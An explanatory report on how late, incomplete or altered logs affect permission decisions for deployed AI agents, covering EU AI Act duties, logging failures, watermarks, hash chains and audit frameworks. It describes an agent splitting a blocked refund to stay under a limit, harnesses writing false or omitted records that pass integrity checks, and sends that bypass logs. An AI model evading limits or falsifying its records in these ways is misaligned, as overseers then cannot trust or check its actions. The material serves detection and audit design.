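# Late or incomplete oversight records and permission decisions for deployed AI systems

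## Oversight records, permissions and who decides

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work. Many of these systems now send messages, change files and move money as well as answer questions. To do this they need permission, which is the authority of an AI system or its operator to act. A permission has a scope (which actions), limits (how much, how often) and a duration. The people who grant permission can seldom watch the system at work, so they depend on oversight records, which are the logs, reports, recordings and documents they use to check what the system did or whether it may keep running.

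Some of these records arrive hours or weeks late, some arrive with gaps, and some never arrive. Whoever is responsible for the permission must then decide what to do with it without some of the evidence.

The problem has become common with the spread of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, counting only public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. They examine whether each consequential action of an agent can be traced to a human, stays within what that human delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. An action is hard to trace or challenge later without a record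 of it.

### A refund agent with an overdue log

For example, a retailer might let its customer-service agent issue refunds of up to €100 without approval. The agent logs its actions. The payment gateway, an outside company that moves the money, keeps its own log and sends it to the retailer every hour. The gateway's log is more useful for checking refunds because it is an independent record, written by neither the agent nor the retailer.

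At 15:00, the file due at 09:00 and all the later ones are still missing, so the log is six hours overdue. The agent's own log shows refunds going out at the usual rate. There is no sign of fraud or malfunction, but neither can be ruled out. The retailer has to decide whether the agent may keep issuing refunds while the files are missing. If it may, any error will continue to cost money that may be hard to recover. If the retailer stops the refunds, customers with valid claims will have to wait, quite possibly because of a network fault at another company.

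Event time is when something happened, and arrival time is when its record reached the person or system that checks it. If the agent issues a refund at 08:05, the record normally arrives with the 09:00 file, 55 minutes later. If the file arrives at 15:30 instead, the gap is 7 hours 25 minutes.

The unchecked period equals the delay plus one reporting interval. The 09:00 file covers refunds from 08:00 onwards, so at 15:00 the file is six hours late but the retailer has seven hours of unconfirmed refunds. A company that receives its log once a day is already a day behind when the log becomes overdue. When records arrive late, whether a refund was permitted depends on the limit in force at the time of the refund, not when its record arrived. For example, if the retailer cuts the refund limit to €20 at noon and the missing files arrive together at 15:30, a €90 refund with an event time of 11:40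 was within the agent's permission, but one with an event time of 12:10 was not.

Lateness and damage are also separate problems. A file can arrive six hours late and still be intact (nobody has changed the entries since they were written) and complete (it contains every event that belongs in it).

### The kinds of record and who writes them

Software writes automatic logs while the system runs. The provider (the company that develops the system) builds the logging function, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) usually holds at least some of the logs. The refund agent's list of its own payments is one such log. The gateway's file is another, though a different company's software produces it.

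Approval records show who authorised what, and when. In the refund case, this might be a supervisor's sign-off on a payment above €100. The law sometimes allows approval to come after the action. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, police who use AI to identify a suspect from earlier footage must request authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority either in advance or within 48 hours (there is an exception for the initial identification of a potential suspect). If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. A system can therefore be in lawful use before an approval record exists.

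The deadline for an incident report runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the AI Act generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if it may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A report can therefore be on time six weeks after the event if nobody noticed the incident for a month. The drafters evidently preferred an early report to a full one, since the European Commission's text of *Article 73* lets a company file an incomplete initial report if it needs to in order to meet the deadline. For the largest general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider that lacks some of the information at first must record that it is missing, so readers don't have to guess whether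 a blank means that nothing happened or that the provider does not know yet.

The provider writes the safety documentation, mostly before deployment. It includes the technical documentation, the declaration that the system conforms to the law, and the entry in a public register. A regulator or buyer reads it to decide whether to permit the system. It cannot replace the missing gateway file, because it describes how an agent should behave and doesn't show which refunds the agent issued this morning.

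### Three deciders and four changes

Three quite different deciders can act on a permission, and they work at very different speeds.

The fastest decision-maker is software that allows or blocks a single action in milliseconds. Surapani and colleagues argue that this check should happen each time the agent calls a tool, rather than through one broad credential issued at the start. In their account, the check should establish not only that the credential is valid but also that the right person delegated this particular action for this task. They trace that authority from the human user to the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tool. In the refund case, the software compares the amount with the €100 limit and allows or blocks the payment. Engineers can also have it block refunds when the newest entry in the gateway log is more than, say, two hours old. But a person will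 have chosen that two-hour limit, probably months earlier and without knowing why the log would be late.

The company that runs the agent has more time and more information. Its staff can phone the gateway, look at the bank balance, or compare the morning's refunds with last week's, and they decide whether the agent keeps running. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing agents, with auditability and interruptibility as separate items. The separation is sensible because at 15:00, with the log overdue, the retailer can stop its agent at any time but can only partly check what the agent has been doing. The report also describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, so the retailer may have to decide whether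 to keep the agent running without being able to fix whatever made the log late.

Regulators are the slowest of the three. Some issue permits, as California's do for driverless cars, and can later change or cancel them. Others, including most of the authorities under the AI Act, police a market that companies can enter without an individual permit. Both kinds take days, weeks or months to act, so a six-hour gap in one retailer's records will normally be over before any official hears of it. Regulators are more likely to learn of a pattern of gaps, or of a single gap during which an accident occurred.

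A decider that wants to change a permission has four options:

- **Withhold**: refuse permission not yet given. The retailer had planned to raise the refund limit to €250 this afternoon and does not.
- **Restrict**: narrow an existing permission. The limit drops to €20, or a member of staff must approve each refund.
- **Suspend**: stop it for a time. The agent issues no refunds until the gateway's files arrive.
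- **Revoke**: end it. The agent loses its refund permission, and getting it back takes a fresh decision.

The right label depends on which permission is meant. If the agent may no longer issue refunds today but may still answer questions about deliveries, the retailer has suspended the refund permission and restricted the agent's overall authority. Blocking a single payment doesn't fall under any of the four labels, because the agent keeps its standing permission. A decider can also give provisional permission before the evidence is complete, with conditions and an expiry date.

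### What EU law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and systems used as safety components in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These include events relevant to identifying a risk or a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. For remote biometric identification, the records must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

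Article 12 concerns the system's ability to generate logs. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs within their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at 16 and 12 months. The legislators said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

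The amending law also clarifies an exemption that may matter more than the delay. If a provider has put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after the system's design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore install a hiring tool in 2027 and run it for years with no duty under the Act to keep a log.

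The articles contain no rule for what happens when a log is late. Articles 12 and 26 set no deadline for a log to reach anyone, so a log cannot strictly be late under them, and neither makes permission depend on a log's arrival. Article 19 covers keeping logs but not delivering them.

Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to consider that normal use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The trigger is risk, not missing information, though a deployer could plausibly have such a reason whenever the log is its only means of seeing a danger, as it might be with a medical device. The provider's position is a little clearer. A system that has stopped recording events no longer meets Article 12, and under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform must immediately correct,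 withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty covers a broken logging function, but does not obviously cover a working one whose output is stuck in a queue.

Regulators must generally ask for a repair before they restrict anything. The European Commission's text of *Article 83* lists formal failings, which include unavailable technical documentation but not logs. For a listed failing, the authority first sets a period for correcting it, and restricts, prohibits, recalls or withdraws the system only if the failing persists. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk first evaluates it against all the Act's requirements, including logging. If the system fails, the operator gets at most 15 working days to act, and provisional restrictions come after that.

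A deployer that does not keep its logs also risks a fine. The text of *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu puts the maximum for breaches of Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a fine does not change whether the deployer has permission to use the system. Article 26 bars use solely because of a missing record in only one case. If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is not in the EU database, it must not use that system. Article 26 has no similar rule for missing logs.

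None of these duties applies to the refund agent. Customer-service refunds are not among the high-risk uses, and the possible harm is mostly financial. The retention duties cover logs that the AI system itself generates, but the overdue file comes from the gateway's software. The retailer's decision at 15:00 will depend on its own policy and its contract with the gateway, if either has a clause on late logs.

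## Late, incomplete, missing and altered records

At 15:00 the retailer knows only that it expected a file and does not have it. The file may be waiting in a queue, the gateway may never have written it, or someone may have deleted it. The right response depends on which of these happened, so the defects need exact definitions.

Once a deadline has passed, the monitor (the person or software that checks the records) cannot tell whether an absent record is late and will still arrive, or is missing and never will. The monitor therefore has to pick a cut-off, treat any record still absent then as missing, and be ready to reverse that decision if the record arrives.

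An incomplete record arrives without something that belongs in it. It may lack whole events, such as 20 of the morning's 400 refunds, or it may list all 400 but leave out a field, such as who approved them.

A record is altered if someone changes, adds or removes entries after the software has written it. Alteration is a failure of integrity, and removing an entry also makes the record incomplete. If the software itself wrote a false entry, the record is false but not altered, so a test for later changes will not detect the error.

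### How gaps arise

The mildest cause of an incomplete record is ordinary delay. The *Test Cloud admin guide* for UiPath's automation software warns that the input and output fields of recent audit entries may be empty at first and usually fill in shortly afterwards. Until then, a reader can see that an AI operation took place but not its input or output. Other gaps in the same logs are permanent. Exports cut off any input or output after 32,767 characters, and customers can choose not to store prompts, in which case UiPath cannot recover them. The software labels these permanent gaps, so a reader can tell them from a fault.

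Microsoft accidentally lost some customers' security logs in September 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, which draws on the company's preliminary review, reports that a fix to the log collection service triggered a bug in the programs that upload logs. The problem began at 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected it on 5 September, but its engineers took another two weeks to introduce a workaround. They repeatedly restarted the programs, which only partly worked. The affected logs included sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and some of the data are permanently lost.

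Microsoft told customers, in a notice quoted by Business Insider, that the bug affected only log collection and not the uptime of any service. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice-president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back a service change and contacted every affected customer. So the services ran normally for more than two weeks while their logs were incomplete, and a customer who checked only that a service was up would not have noticed the gaps.

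In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads a company's documents, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. He describes the flaw in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft rated it "important", scheduled the full fix for 17 August and told him that it did not plan to notify customers. Another researcher had reported the same problem a year earlier.

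Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault as a file name missing from the audit event, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes it as an empty log entry. In both descriptions an entry existed, so a count of entries would have been correct. A test in the first article showed that the file names were back by 22 August.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a case in which whole types of event were missing from the logs. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Microsoft stated in its documentation that the tool logged administrative changes by default. In August 2025 Datadog's researchers made a series of such changes to a test agent. Copilot Studio did not log four types: changes to authentication, changes to logging settings, sharing the agent and publishing a new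 version. The researchers waited 24 hours, the normal maximum delay, before calling the entries missing. Microsoft had fixed all four gaps by October. By November two of the four types were again not being logged reliably, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault.

Datadog Security Labs knew the log was faulty because its researchers had caused the missing events themselves. The retailer could do the same by issuing a €1 test refund every hour and checking that it appears in the gateway's file. It would have to keep testing, since a log that passes once could fail later.

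### Telling the defects apart

A test refund shows that the log is working, but not that it contains every other refund. To find missing entries, the monitor needs sequence numbers, which go up by one with each entry. If the gateway's entries run from 4,101 to 4,180 and resume at 4,184, the monitor can tell that entries 4,181 to 4,183 are missing. But if the file ends at 4,180, the monitor cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the gateway stopped there too. It also cannot use them to detect an event that the software never numbered.

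A heartbeat, a message that a system sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, can show whether entries are missing from the end of the sequence. If the last entry received is 4,180, a heartbeat that reports "last entry 4,183" shows that three entries have yet to arrive, and one that reports "last entry 4,180" shows that none are outstanding. A bare "still running" message is much less useful, because a program can keep sending it after its log uploads have failed.

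Correlation identifiers link the records of one piece of work across several systems. The customer's request, the agent's decision, the supervisor's approval and the gateway's payment might all carry the reference R-2093. If one of the four records is missing, the monitor knows which record to request and from whom. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires that an auditor who holds one record be able to identify the related records even when they are unavailable. It also calls for a format that distinguishes "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here", because a blank space could mean either.

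In the refund case, the signals would point to different defects:

| What the monitor sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No file, but heartbeats with a rising entry number | The gateway is recording payments and the file is late |
| No file and no heartbeats | The gateway or the connection is down, and late and missing look the same |
| A file whose numbers skip | Missing events |
| A file with unbroken numbers and blank fields | Missing fields |
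| A file that looks complete but lacks references in the agent's log | One of the two logs is wrong |

### Watermarks

Deadlines work well for hourly files. But many logs arrive as a continuous stream from many machines, with entries out of order, so there is no single file whose absence would reveal a gap. Engineers handle this with a watermark, an estimate of the time up to which the data are complete.

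In *The Dataflow Model* (2015), Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues describe how Google processes streams of data in which records can arrive late. They argue that designers should stop expecting the data to become complete and assume they will never know whether they have all of it. For example, if someone watches videos on a phone with no connection, the phone will upload the viewing records only when it reconnects.

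*Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) defines a perfect watermark w using each record's event time e and arrival time p. For every record, w(p) < e, so when a record arrives, the watermark is still earlier than the record's event time. The watermark must also never move backwards, and it must keep advancing in the long run. The gateway's last file covered refunds up to 08:00, so at 15:00 the watermark is at 08:00, seven hours behind.

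This makes the watermark a better trigger for an automatic stop than the age of the newest entry. Suppose the 14:00 file gets through while the five before it are stuck. The newest entry is about an hour old, so a two-hour limit on its age would let refunds continue, although those from 08:00 to 13:00 are unconfirmed. After a quiet night, the same limit would block refunds even if nothing was missing. Akidau and colleagues describe a related problem in the 2021 paper, where a system without a watermark cannot distinguish a real drop in activity from slow inputs when a count falls.

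A perfect watermark is possible when each source writes its entries in time order and the system can track how far it has read. Otherwise engineers have to estimate the watermark. The simplest method assumes a maximum delay and keeps the watermark that far, say ten minutes, behind the events now arriving. The 2021 paper reports that fixed delays work badly. They hold results back needlessly when the system is healthy and are too short when something has gone wrong. The method it prefers is to measure recent delays, fit a statistical distribution to them and set the watermark back by, for example, the 99.9th percentile. Even if the fit is good, about one record in a thousand will then arrive behind the watermark.

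The 2015 paper works through what happens to such a record. A system adds up numbers in two-minute windows. For the window from 12:00 to 12:02 it has received a 5 when the watermark passes 12:02, so it reports a total of 5. Then a 9 arrives that belongs to the same window. The system could respond in several ways:

- It could ignore the 9 and leave the total at 5. The 2021 paper advises anyone who does this to measure how much data they are dropping.
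- It could report the 9 alone and leave the recipient to add it up (the 2015 paper calls this discarding).
- It could report 14 as a replacement for the 5 (accumulating).
- It could withdraw the 5 and then report 14 (accumulating and retracting).

Akidau and colleagues say that an earlier result must be withdrawn when later calculations depend on it. This seems to apply to permission decisions. If the retailer raised the agent's limit because the log showed five faulty refunds, and the true number was 14, then someone needs to tell whoever raised the limit that the count was wrong, not just replace the number in a database.

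### Why a store should keep both timestamps

Event time determines which limit applied to a refund, while arrival time shows what the retailer could have known when it decided. Database researchers have long made a similar distinction between valid time and transaction time, according to the 2021 paper.

Suppose the retailer let the agent continue at 15:00, and the files that arrived at 15:30 showed 40 duplicate refunds between 10:00 and noon. A manager who later sorts the log by event time will see duplicates from 10:00 and may well conclude that the supervisor ignored them. But a search for entries that arrived by 15:00 returns none of the duplicates. Without recorded arrival times, nobody could show that the supervisor could not have seen the duplicates in the gateway's log.

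This works only if the store never overwrites an entry. In Tallam's design, a correction is a new record that refers to the old one, so both remain and each has its own arrival time.

A system can stamp each record with its arrival time and treat that as the event time. The 2015 paper notes that this gives a perfect watermark and no late data, and recommends it where true event times don't matter. They do matter for permissions. If the limit was lowered at noon, a permitted refund from 11:40 whose record arrived after noon would be classed as a violation.

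The two timestamps also come from different clocks, since the source records the event time and the recipient records the arrival time. If the gateway's clock runs ten minutes fast, a refund issued at 11:55 will appear to have happened at 12:05, after the limit changed. A source can also backdate an entry's event time, but not its arrival time.

### What a record has to contain

A log can arrive on time, with no numbers skipped, and still not contain what an auditor needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide the requirements into five dimensions, with two metrics for each:

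| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity: the average share of necessary fields present for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows. Gap burden: the total length of the phases it does not show |
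| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: the time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
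| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed). Verification cost: the time and computing power needed to check |

If a log lists 380 of a morning's 400 refunds, and each entry has four of the five necessary fields, the action coverage rate is 380/400, or 95%, and record fidelity is 4/5, or 80%. Even with these rates, if the missing field is always the approver, nobody can use the log to check the rule that a supervisor must approve refunds above €100, not even for the 380 refunds it lists.

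Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. If a rule requires a certain field and none of the relevant entries contain it, the record cannot show whether the system complied, however many events it lists. They acknowledge that the result is not deep. It also depends on what counts as a required field. If a rule sets two conditions and the log shows that one was broken, that proves a violation without evidence about the other. But the practical lesson is sound. When Copilot's audit entries for some requests lacked file names, nobody could use them to check whether it had followed a rule about which files it could open, and more entries of the same kind would not have helped.

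Companies have to choose in advance which fields to record, because an auditor cannot add information that the software never captured. Recording this information seems to add little delay. The paper cites a test of Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

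Lifecycle coverage is easier to overlook. Suppose an agent tries to refund €150 and the software blocks it for exceeding the limit. The agent then sends the same customer two refunds of €75. A log of completed payments will show two refunds within the limit. Only a record of the blocked attempt would show that the agent split a refund it had been refused. The paper acknowledges that its phase metric cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. It suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treats the problem as open.

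The framework has two weaknesses for anyone deciding on a permission. First, its coverage metrics divide what the log contains by what actually happened, so an auditor can calculate them in a test or with an independent record, but not from the log alone. Second, it classes detection latency as a diagnostic measure that does not affect whether a system is auditable, so a system whose records always arrive six weeks late could pass.

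### What hash chains and signatures protect

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes entry 40, the fingerprint stored in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it.

Deleting the last entry in a hash chain leaves the rest of the chain valid, because no later entry refers to it. Tallam ran 2,000 trials that each deleted one record at random, and a plain hash chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. All the misses were at the end of the chain. When the system also certified the chain's latest fingerprint at regular intervals, it detected every deletion. The 88.2% depends on the length of the logs, since a random deletion from a 1,000-entry log would hit the last entry only once in 1,000 times. Someone who wanted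 to hide recent conduct would delete the latest entries rather than random ones.

A digital signature also shows who wrote an entry, and outsiders can check it without relying on the system that produced it. *Auditable Agents* therefore places signed records at the top of its integrity scale, above hash-chained records and logs that only prevent deletions.

All these methods work only after the software has written an entry, so they cannot reveal an event that it never recorded or a statement that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding harness. A harness is the code that connects an AI model to its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. They added a hash chain to the harness and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model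 had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check.

### Records from a second writer

*Hearsay* mainly benchmarks whether someone who was not present can check an agent's record. Five harnesses ran fourteen short programming tasks with models from three vendors, for 364 runs in all. Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen widely available agent frameworks and found that only the harness writes the record in all sixteen. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three keep only a log that the harness itself adds entries to.

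Some records had gaps even though nobody had tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or one like it, affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one vendor's model, yet the records of those runs looked complete. Among 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

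The researchers then gave the records to three AI models and a panel of people. Records turned out to be useful for finding out what had gone wrong: the models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, against 17% or less when they saw only the final code. They were much worse at noticing that a record was wrong. The researchers altered one place in each of 115 records, and compared how often readers flagged the altered copies and the clean originals:

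| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Another model had failed to pick out these careful alterations when shown them beside the originals, so clumsy ones would presumably be easier to spot. Omissions were even harder to detect, and Claude and DeepSeek could not reliably distinguish records that lacked a reply from honest ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. A stronger model might notice more, but a consistent record with a reply left out may contain no sign of the omission.

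As a remedy, a separate process outside the harness kept its own ledger of every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the record. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, while those found only in the record had been invented or changed.

In runs on three harnesses, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, using rules the researchers had fixed beforehand. The same rules later found 52 of 56 alterations in records from the other two harnesses, and the check for invented entries again raised no false alarms. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. The comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean records under the exceptions chosen in advance, and one after the researchers added more exceptions.

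The ledger of messages won't reveal false information that the harness both gives the model and writes in its log, because the ledger will contain the same information. The researchers created this situation by making failed tests look like passes. The ledger's separate record of programs revealed the deception in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The experiments covered only programming tasks of seven minutes or less, so they provide little evidence about agents that run for days.

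The ledger is also only partly independent, because the operator runs the process that writes it. The operator could rewrite it without leaving a trace unless someone else held a copy. In this case, the model's vendor had its own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and they matched the ledger exactly.

The retailer's payment gateway already keeps a record of payments separate from the agent's log. Once the gateway's files arrive, the retailer can look for payments that the agent did not log and for logged refunds that the gateway never paid. The files will not show approvals or blocked attempts, since these never reach the gateway. At 15:00, the retailer can compare the two records only up to 08:00, so for the seven hours since then it has only the agent's own record of its refunds.

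## What a missing record proves

The agent's own log can prove only those facts about its refunds since 08:00 that follow logically from what the log contains. Where the log proves nothing, the retailer can still estimate how likely a fault is, and in a lawsuit a court may hold the gap against whoever caused it.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) requires a checkable claim to name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" names none of these, while "Every refund today was within the limit in force when the agent issued it, according to the gateway's log" names nearly all of them. The requirement comes from professional assurance, where practitioners must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the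 evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one such action broke the policy. It is supported if the records capture every such action and all of them complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

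Zhao uses a short lemma about different histories that leave the same records to prove that "undecidable" is sometimes the only correct verdict. For example, an agent might issue refunds A and B, both within the limit, and log them. Or it might also issue refund C, for €900, and leave it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent issued refund C, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

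The gateway's file, unlike signatures and hash chains, would settle the question because it would list refund C in only one of the two versions.

Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. If one of the gateway's files arrives and shows a €900 refund, the claim is false, whatever the other files contain. To support the claim, the retailer needs evidence about every refund, and evidence that there were no others.

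Some violations are failures to do something required, such as getting a supervisor's approval for a refund above €100. To prove that the approval was never given, an auditor needs a record of the refund and a complete list of approvals for the relevant period. If the list has a gap, the approval may be in the missing part.

The proofs assume that an agent and its operator may omit actions from their logs but never invent them, and that independent log sources such as the gateway are accurate. The first assumption does not always hold, since Dai and colleagues made a harness log a sentence the model never produced. But an operator has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent, so the assumption seems reasonable for most contradictions.

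A company can often get a verdict from incomplete records if its claims allow for some exceptions and it knows how many records are missing. Suppose the gateway's numbering shows 400 refunds, but only 380 entries arrive, all for refunds within the limit. The claim that every refund was within the limit is undecidable, and would be even if only one entry were missing. But the claim that at least 95% were within the limit is supported, because it would be true even if all 20 missing refunds exceeded the limit. Professional auditors handle small gaps using sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter), which Zhao leaves aside.

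### An email agent with a lost log

Zhao applies the three verdicts to an invented firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version applies to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. The agent logs what it sends, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

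At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows emails to any address. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the claim is true.

The records for an email of 4 March match and show that it complied. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment.

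On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name from its own chat window, but no grant. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant either. The email therefore broke the policy, which contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have meant to send the email, so this finding establishes only that nobody approved it in the way the policy requires.

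The email labelled tx-31 looks almost the same. The agent's log again names no grant, and the auditor again finds none on the server. But this time the firm has lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, and the agent's entry lacks the correlation identifier that might have led the auditor to related records. A user may have approved a grant and the migration destroyed the evidence, or nobody may have approved anything. The surviving records would be the same either way, so the verdict on tx-31 is undecidable. Zhao warns that reporting a violation would be an error, because the absence is "in the record and may not be in the world".

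The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a finding about record-keeping. The undecidable verdict doesn't excuse the firm for losing the log. The two findings also call for different repairs and probably concern different people. Better backups would prevent another loss, but restricting the agent would not. If the auditor wrote only "tx-31: no approval found", most readers would conclude that the agent had sent an unapproved email.

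An undecidable verdict can change if someone finds a backup of the server's log. If the backup contains a matching grant, tx-31 complied; if it is complete and contains none, tx-31 did not comply. Other traces may also help. Nian and colleagues report controlled experiments in which they partly recovered information about who was responsible without the conventional logs.

In the last part of the case, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The log's signature is valid. The agent could have sent the extra email by a route that bypasses its log, a person using the same account could have sent it, or the log could have lost an entry. The gateway's record proves that the email exists but not that the agent sent it, so the auditor cannot yet count it against the agent. Zhao suggests that the gateway also record which program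 sent each email.

The case is a teaching example, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors who use the method reach the right verdicts.

### Complete logs that leave a legal question open

Even a log with no missing entries may be unable to settle a legal question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a bare log, which lists each action, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. Such a log cannot answer four questions that a regulator or court might ask:

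| Question | What the bare log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Whether the content was protected, and whether the channel led outside |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Who had the authority to override the system, and whether they had time to use it |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether the information one agent sent came from a source behind the barrier |
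| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | What the authority covered, and whether anyone had revoked it by then |

In each case the record has to link events to the legal category, for example by marking a file as protected data, and show whichever relation between events the question is about.

Janssen gives the example of two agents in one organisation. The first is allowed to read confidential information about a deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that each did what it was allowed to do. The organisation has a problem only if information the first agent read reached the second agent's message, and the log would look the same either way. The same-records lemma applies here too, even though the log has no missing entries.

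In the refund case, the retailer can check the €100 limit with a log of refund amounts. To check whether the supervisor who approved a larger refund still had the authority to do so, the retailer also needs a record of when it gave the supervisor that authority and when it took it away.

Janssen presents these features as necessary but not sufficient, since a log can have both and still be false or incomplete. The argument rests on the four examples. A planned experiment, which has no results yet, would give three panels of experts different versions of the same records and compare how many questions each panel answers correctly. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if logs in real use already contain this information.

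### When lateness is evidence of a fault

Even when the verdict is undecidable, the retailer may have good reason to think that the agent probably complied, or that it probably didn't. A late file should change the retailer's estimate only if files are late more often, or less often, when something is wrong with the agent.

Suppose the agent has a fault on 1% of days, and the gateway's records are late on 5% of sound days and 40% of faulty days. (These figures are invented.) Over 10,000 days, the retailer would expect:

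| | Records late | Records on time | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty days | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound days | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Of the 535 days with late records, 40 are faulty, or about 7.5%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(fault | late) = (0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.004 / 0.0535 ≈ 0.075

A fault is considerably more likely on days with late records, but more than 92% of those days still have no fault. Punctual records are mild evidence against a fault, lowering its probability from 1% to about 0.6%.

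A late record multiplies the odds of a fault by the ratio of the two rates of lateness, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is 40% to 5%, or eight, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99.

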